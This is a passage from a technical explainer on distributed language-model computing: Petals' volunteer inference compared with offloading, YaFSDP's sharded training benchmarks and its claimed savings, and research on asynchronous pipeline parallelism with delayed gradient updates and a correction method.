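A text of this length takes thousands of transfers, so at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, few attempts finish without a failure. When there are no failures, restarting is faster than Petals, a difference the researchers attribute to their own code being less mature. For short texts of 128 tokens, running without a cache was about as fast as Petals at the highest failure rate (3.44 against 3.38).

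### Petals against offloading

Someone with a single GPU could also run BLOOM by offloading, but the computer would have to load all the weights onto the GPU again for every token. At 8 bits, the weights take up 176 gigabytes. The fastest connection the researchers considered carries 32 gigabytes per second, so each token would take at least 5.5 seconds (at most 0.18 tokens per second), even if the GPU computed instantly.

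The table shows Petals' results over a one-gigabit network with little delay and on 14 real servers in Europe and North America. The large batch is 64 texts of 128 tokens each.

| Model and hardware | One token at a time, steps per second: Petals | Offloading | Large batch, tokens per second: Petals | Offloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, three T4s | 2.29 | 0.139 | 155 | 140 |
| BLOOM, three A100s | 1.71 | 0.0495 | 254 | 152 |
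| BLOOM, 14 real servers | 0.83 | 0.18 (theoretical limit) | 179 | 170 (theoretical limit) |

The project advertises Petals as up to ten times faster than offloading. The researchers' measurements of offloading support this claim. Petals was 16 times as fast for Llama 2, and still 11 times as fast with a 100-megabit connection and 100 milliseconds of delay. The 14 real servers were only 4.6 times as fast as the theoretical limit of offloading. Borzunov and colleagues describe both gaps as about an order of magnitude, which somewhat overstates the second.

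Petals' advantage over offloading mostly disappears with large batches, because offloading then loads each layer once for thousands of tokens, and Petals can even be slower. When ten people with an RTX 3090 each used Petals at once over 100-megabit connections, each processed at most 28 tokens per second, compared with 109 by offloading alone. Petals therefore suits chatbots and other interactive uses better than bulk processing on slow connections.

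### Fine-tuning without changing the servers

Updating all of BLOOM's parameters with Adam, a common optimizer, would take almost three terabytes of GPU memory. Petals users instead train a small number of extra parameters, which stay on their own computers. These can be a few learned vectors placed before the text (a "soft prompt") or small additions to the layers (adapters). The client sends a batch through the chain of servers, computes the error and sends gradients back. Servers pass the gradients through their layers but never update their weights, so many users can fine-tune for different tasks on the same servers at the same time. Users can then publish the parameters they trained for others to download.

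### Privacy and dishonest servers

A server that holds the first layers can reconstruct a user's text from the activations it receives. Petals' package page, *Run large language models at home, BitTorrent-style*, warns that strangers process users' data in the public swarm. For sensitive data, Borzunov and colleagues recommend using only trusted servers or setting up a private swarm. Either could work for laboratories that trust one another, but neither gives an individual a private way to use strangers' GPUs. Borzunov and colleagues mention two possible future solutions, privacy-preserving hardware and secure multi-party computation, which lets machines compute on data that none of them can read.

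Servers can also return wrong results, by accident or on purpose. Borzunov and colleagues suggested having special peers test servers with disguised requests and ban any that fail. Clients could also send the same request through two separate chains and compare the answers, which would double the computation. Another open problem was that people could use Petals without contributing a GPU. The researchers proposed reward points that contributors could spend on faster service.

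### Use and successors

In *Petals*, Willison reported in January 2023 that he had used Petals to run BLOOM from Google Colab and that it "worked exactly as advertised". The project later added newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, and its GitHub repository has more than 10,700 stars, according to SourcePulse's *petals by bigscience-workshop*.

Development has since stalled. RepositoryStats' *bigscience-workshop / petals* dates the latest release to September 2023, and Ecosyste.ms dates the last code update to September 2024. It is unclear whether volunteers still run the public swarm in 2026, but researchers continue to use the software on their own machines.

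In *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran Petals on three GPUs in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania. Network transfers took 56.6% of the time, compared with 17.8% in a data center. Bandwidth mattered more here than in the original tests because the servers handled 32 texts at once, so each hop carried 416 kilobytes.

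Their extension of Petals, BloomBee, overlaps transfers with computation and compresses activations without losing information. On a 20-megabit network, it generated 67 tokens per second with a 30-billion-parameter model, or about two per second for each text. This was 1.76 times as many as Petals. At 500 megabits, none of its techniques helped with this model, and BloomBee turned them off. The comparison may also overstate BloomBee's advantage. The 416 kilobytes match 32 tokens' activations at 16 bits, so Petals apparently ran without the 8-bit rounding that would have halved its traffic. BloomBee's lossless method saved only a quarter. Chen and colleagues avoid rounding because it can reduce accuracy, though the Petals researchers saw no noticeable effect on the generated text.

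Block's *Mesh LLM*, a newer open-source project, also pools spare GPUs. It splits a model across several machines only if the model doesn't fit on one.

For training, Pluralis adopted SWARM's way of splitting a model. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combines such pipelines with a low-communication method similar to the one behind Covenant-72B. Well-equipped participants hold a full copy of the model, while groups of weaker machines split one between them and shrink the activations they exchange by 87.5%. In a simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, the GPUs in such a group stayed busy more than 97% of the time at 100 megabits per second or more. However, using this compression in every group raised the perplexity of a 512-million-parameter model from 15.4 to 16.7 (higher is worse), even after the researchers tuned the training settings.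 Compressing only half the copies raised it to 16.5.

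## YaFSDP and asynchronous pipelines: faster training inside the data center

GPUs in a data center have far faster links than volunteers' computers, but they can also spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. In 2024, Yandex released YaFSDP, a library that reduces this waiting in sharded data parallelism, the method the SWARM researchers had rejected for use over slow connections. In 2026, Yandex researchers and academic partners studied pipelines that start on the next batch without waiting for the previous one to finish. Mikhail Khrushchev, a Yandex developer, worked on both projects.

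### Sharded data parallelism

Training takes several times as much memory as the model itself. In a common setup, each parameter takes up 2 bytes, its gradient takes another 2, and the optimizer's data takes 12 (a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages). A model with 70 billion parameters needs 1,120 gigabytes, and an A100 GPU holds at most 80. Ordinary data parallelism would put all 1,120 gigabytes on every GPU, while sharding gives each GPU an equal slice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts that slice at 140 gigabytes with eight GPUs, which is still too much. With 256 GPUs, it shrinks to 4.4 gigabytes.

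The best-known implementation is PyTorch's FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel), which works through the model one layer at a time:

1. Every GPU collects the missing slices of the layer's parameters from the other GPUs. This operation is an all-gather.
2. It runs the layer on its own examples and deletes the slices it borrowed.
3. On the way back, it collects the layer's parameters again and computes their gradients.
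4. The GPUs add up their gradients, and each keeps only the part of the total that matches its own slice. This is a reduce-scatter.

Each GPU then updates its slice. Training stays mathematically the same, but the GPUs exchange more data. *Quantized Distributed Training of Large Models with Convergence Guarantees* (2023) describes two all-gathers and one reduce-scatter per step. For a model with 70 billion 16-bit parameters, each of these operations moves about 140 gigabytes into or out of every GPU, for a total of about 420 gigabytes. In a data center this takes seconds, and the GPUs can do much of it while they compute.

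### What YaFSDP changes

Yandex released YaFSDP ("Yet another Fully Sharded Data Parallel") on June 11, 2024. Khrushchev, Frolov and Vasilev describe it in *YaFSDP* (2024) as a framework for Transformer-like networks that reduces the overhead of communication and memory operations. Yandex built it to save money, and argued in its announcement that companies with their own language models, which include Yandex, spend heavily on GPU time.

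Turing Post quotes the developers on two problems they had with FSDP. The first is that it allocates memory for layers as it goes and sometimes takes much more than it needs. According to *Chopper* (2025), a study of inefficiency in language model training, this happens because FSDP may reserve space for the next layer before it has released the previous one, and the timing is unpredictable. The second problem is what the developers called the "give-way effect". Before the GPUs can combine a layer's gradients, they have to run many small preparatory operations alongside the main computation. These delay the transfer, which in turn delays the main computation.

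YaFSDP replaces the changing allocations with two fixed buffers for parameters, one for odd-numbered layers and one for even-numbered. While a GPU computes layer 5 from one buffer, it can collect the parameters of layer 6 into the other. A layer of Meta's Llama 2 70B has about 860 million parameters, so the two buffers take up about 3.4 gigabytes at 16 bits, however many layers the model has. YaFSDP also uses a pair of buffers for gradients.

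A developer's post on Hugging Face lists two smaller changes. YaFSDP collects the normalization layers, which keep activations at a steady scale, once at the start of each step and averages their gradients only at the end. In Llama 2 70B, these layers contain about 1.3 million parameters, so a full copy takes less than 3 megabytes. YaFSDP also postpones part of the gradient averaging. A reduce-scatter sums the gradients, but training needs their average, so each GPU has to divide by the number of GPUs. YaFSDP does this division once, at the end of the backward pass, which leaves less to do between transfers.

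FSDP already overlapped communication with computation. According to PyTorch's documentation, FSDP must request the next layer's parameters early during the backward pass, or the two would not overlap. YaFSDP closes the remaining gaps in that overlap.

The memory YaFSDP frees can also speed up training. When activations don't fit, developers use activation checkpointing, which keeps only some of them and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. For Llama 2 70B with 8,192 tokens, this reduces activations from over 110 gigabytes to 5, according to Turing Post. But if every layer uses checkpointing, the GPU runs the whole forward pass twice, which adds about a third to the computation. With more free memory, some layers can skip checkpointing.

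### Benchmarks and savings

Khrushchev and colleagues timed YaFSDP against FSDP on 64 to 256 A100s. Each GPU processed one sequence per step. These are some of the results:

| Model | GPUs | Tokens per sequence | FSDP, seconds per step | YaFSDP, seconds per step | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 9.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 8,192 | 2.29 | 2.23 | 2.7% |
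| Llama 2 34B | 256 | 2,048 | 4.50 | 3.51 | 22.0% |
| Llama 2 34B | 256 | 4,096 | 5.81 | 5.33 | 8.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 256 | 2,048 | 8.87 | 6.97 | 21.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 256 | 4,096 | 11.93 | 11.07 | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 256 | 2,048 | 9.76 | 7.17 | 26.6% |

The best result, for Llama 3 70B, is 36% more steps per hour. The gains shrink quickly with longer sequences, most likely because the traffic depends on the number of parameters, not the amount of text. Doubling the sequence length at least doubles the computation, so more of the same transfers can overlap with it, and FSDP leaves less idle time for YaFSDP to remove. Meta trained Llama 2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens and Llama 3 on 8,192. The tests closest to those conditions show savings of 2 to 8%, and there is no test of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8,192 tokens.

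The table may understate YaFSDP's benefit. Khrushchev and colleagues list one number of checkpointed layers per comparison, so both libraries apparently recomputed the same number. A user short of memory could recompute fewer layers with YaFSDP.

In its announcement, Yandex said YaFSDP could save about 150 GPUs when training a 70-billion-parameter model, worth $0.5 million to $1.5 million a month. If each step takes 20 to 26.6% less time, the same job needs at most that much less hardware, so saving 150 GPUs would take a cluster of roughly 560 to 750. The largest benchmark used 256 GPUs, and even the best result, 26.6%, would save only 68 of them. With the 7.2% gain at 4,096 tokens, a company would need about 2,100 GPUs to save 150. The dollar figures assume a price of about $4.60 to $13.70 per GPU-hour, so a company that pays less for its GPUs would save less.

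### Rivals and uptake

Yandex called YaFSDP the most effective publicly available tool of its kind, but its benchmarks compare it only with the original FSDP. PyTorch was already replacing that version with FSDP2, which slices each parameter tensor separately and manages memory more predictably. *TorchTitan* (2024), which describes PyTorch's platform for training language models, reports that FSDP2 used 7% less memory than FSDP on Llama 2 7B and was 1.5% faster. YaFSDP's speedups on the same model were larger, at 2.3 to 9.9%, but the two tests are not directly comparable. FSDP2 therefore fixes some of the problems the Yandex developers described, though *Chopper* notes that it has to make extra copies of data around each transfer.

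More competing methods have appeared since. *SS-HSDP* (2026) compares a new sharding method with FSDP2, veScale-FSDP and Megatron-FSDP, but not with YaFSDP. On 128 GPUs, the new method used the hardware up to 21.7% more efficiently than the best of the three, partly because it avoids copying weights and gradients.

Sharding libraries also have to support newer optimizers. AdamW, long the standard choice for language models, updates each parameter separately, so it works on any slice of the parameters. Muon, a 2024 optimizer that several large language models have adopted, needs a whole matrix of parameters. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) explains that veScale-FSDP can gather a full matrix on one GPU, compute the update there and send the pieces back.

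YaFSDP has attracted modest interest. Its repository has 967 stars on GitHub, less than a tenth of Petals' total, and eight contributors, several with Yandex email addresses, according to Ecosyste.ms' *YaFSDP*. A launch post on Hugging Face advertised that YaFSDP works with that company's training tools, but the examples require a software image with modified versions of those tools. Stars are a poor guide to use, though, and a company could train with YaFSDP without announcing it.

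### Idle time in pipelines

Sharding works less well for mixture-of-experts models because they have more parameters to transfer without a matching increase in computation. Some developers of very large models have therefore returned to pipeline parallelism, which sends activations between stages instead of parameters.

An ordinary pipeline has a different weakness. Suppose it has 16 stages and splits each batch into 32 portions. The last stage has nothing to do until the first portion has passed through the other 15, and the first stage has to wait at the end for the last gradients to come back. Only then can all the stages update their parameters and start the next batch. Engineers call these idle periods bubbles. In a standard schedule with P stages and M portions, the ratio of idle time to computing time is

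(P − 1) / M

In this example it is 15/32, so each step takes 47% longer than the computation alone. More portions would lower this overhead, but the batch can't grow indefinitely. DualPipe, a more elaborate schedule from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reduces it to 15–22%.

In *One-Step Gradient Delay is Not a Barrier for Large-Scale Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel*, Zmushko, Petrov and colleagues (2026) examined how to remove the bubbles altogether. Yandex Research lists the study among its papers on Hugging Face, and the co-authors include researchers from two other Russian institutions and one in Abu Dhabi.

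An asynchronous pipeline begins the next batch while the current one is still passing through, so its gradients are stale. In PipeDream, a schedule from 2019, each stage updates its parameters after every portion. The delay then differs from stage to stage and grows with the length of the pipeline. Zmushko and colleagues instead used PipeDream-2BW, a 2021 variant that updates each stage only after a full batch. If there are at least P − 1 portions, every stage has a delay of exactly one step, however long the pipeline is. The price is one extra copy of the parameters. If x stands for the parameters and uₜ for the update that the optimizer computes from the gradient of step t, training follows

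xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − uₜ₋₁

DeDLOC's optional delayed updates have the same form.

### Why the optimizer matters

Many researchers had believed that such a delay makes training unstable. Zmushko and colleagues tested ten optimizers with and without the delay, keeping all other settings the same. They trained models with 135 million and 360 million parameters on web text, using about 20 tokens per parameter. The table shows the final loss (prediction error) of the 360-million-parameter model for five of the optimizers. The last column shows results with the researchers' correction.

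| Optimizer | No delay | One-step delay | Delay with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2.578 | 2.590 | 2.583 |
| SOAP | 2.581 | 2.608 | 2.590 |
| Adan | 2.641 | 2.651 | 2.653 |
| MARS | 2.615 | 2.897 | 2.657 |
| AdamW | 2.612 | 2.890 | 2.640 |

The delay raised the loss by 0.278 with AdamW and by 0.012 with Muon, where loss differences of about 0.001 are noise. In perplexity, that is a rise from 13.6 to 18.0 with AdamW and from 13.2 to 13.3 with Muon. AdamW was the usual optimizer when engineers developed the first asynchronous pipelines, which may explain why these pipelines have a bad reputation.

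Momentum seems to account for much of the difference. Most optimizers follow a running average of recent gradients,

mₜ = β mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) gₜ

where g is the newest gradient. With β = 0.9, the newest gradient contributes 10% of the average, and with β = 0.98, Adan's default, only 2%. The higher β was, the less the delay hurt, and this held for every optimizer that Zmushko and colleagues tested in this way. Their hypothesis is that an optimizer that relies more on its history depends less on any one stale gradient.

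AdamW can't take full advantage of this. Raising its β from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the smaller model's loss from 2.877 to 2.939 even without a delay. When the researchers delayed only the running average and kept the rest of AdamW up to date, the loss was about as bad as with a full delay, which also suggests that momentum is the problem. But AdamW's stale updates were no further from the correct ones than Muon's, so the size of the error alone doesn't explain why the delay hurts AdamW so much.

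Smaller batches also reduced the harm from the delay. With AdamW, the gap between delayed and ordinary training could almost disappear, but only at batch sizes where ordinary training also performed worse. AdamW's best result with a delay was still more than 0.06 worse than its best without one, while Muon's was about 0.01 worse.

### Correcting for the delay

The researchers tried several known remedies. Starting training without a delay helped most optimizers, but the loss could jump when the delay began. Removing the delay near the end of training made almost no difference.

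Their own correction starts from the observation that uₜ₋₁ arrives one step late. It should have been applied in the previous step, when the optimizer used uₜ₋₂ instead. The error in that step was therefore uₜ₋₂ − uₜ₋₁, and adding it to the current step gives

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − uₜ₋₁ + (uₜ₋₂ − uₜ₋₁) = xₜ − 2uₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₂

Suppose a parameter's last update was 3 and its new one is 5. The optimizer moves the parameter by 7, which is the new update plus the 2 by which the last step fell short. Over many steps, the intermediate terms cancel out, so the total movement is the sum of all the known updates plus the latest update again, as a guess at the one still missing. SAPipe, a 2022 method for data parallelism, makes nearly the same prediction in a different way. Zmushko and colleagues noticed this connection only after their main experiments.

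The correction removed more than half of the loss increase with Muon and 90% with AdamW, but made Adan and NAdam slightly worse. It works only on the optimizer's finished updates. Training failed when the researchers corrected the raw gradients instead.

They also proved that delayed Muon converges under certain assumptions. In their bound on the remaining error, the delay changes the noise term from √μ ρσ to

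√(2μ) √(ρ²σ² + 8(Lη)²)

Here σ measures the noise in the gradients, ρ depends on the size of the matrix, μ is the weight of the newest gradient, L limits how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move, and η is the step size. With small steps, the added term 8(Lη)² is small. This version of the proof assumes that the loss function has a fairly simple shape, which may not be true for a large neural network. Another version doesn't need that assumption but guarantees only that the gradient becomes small at some point in training. The bound is looser with the correction than without it, so only experiments support using the correction.

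### The 10-billion-parameter run

For their largest test, Zmushko and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, using Muon and 64 GPUs. The model uses about 0.65 billion of its parameters for each token. The final loss was 1.906 without a delay, 1.911 with one, and 1.906 with both the delay and the correction. To the researchers' knowledge, no one had previously trained a model this large with an asynchronous pipeline without losing quality.

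On eight standard tests, the corrected model averaged 58.8% and the conventional one 59.2%. Most of that difference comes from WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, where the corrected model scored 56.7% against 59.0%. The model trained with a delay but no correction averaged 59.0%, so the correction didn't improve the average score on these tests. The extra copy of the parameters and the correction together used less than 1.5 gigabytes per GPU.

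Zmushko and colleagues calculated the time saved rather than measuring it. They assumed that all communication happens during computation, and they warn that real speeds also depend on the hardware and the code. With 16 stages and each batch split into 64 portions, the standard schedule would take 23% longer than an asynchronous one, and DualPipe would take 7 to 11% longer. A developer who already uses a good synchronous schedule therefore has much less to gain than the comparison with the standard schedule suggests.

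The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully explain why momentum helps and that they explored combinations of batch size and learning rate only on their smallest model. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the damage from the delay did not grow between 50 and 200 billion training tokens, but they have not tested the trillions of tokens that developers now use for leading models. They see promise in WPipe, a schedule that delays updates for only half of the model. It lowered AdamW's loss under delay from 2.890 to 2.720 before any correction, but they have tried it only on the 360-million-parameter model.
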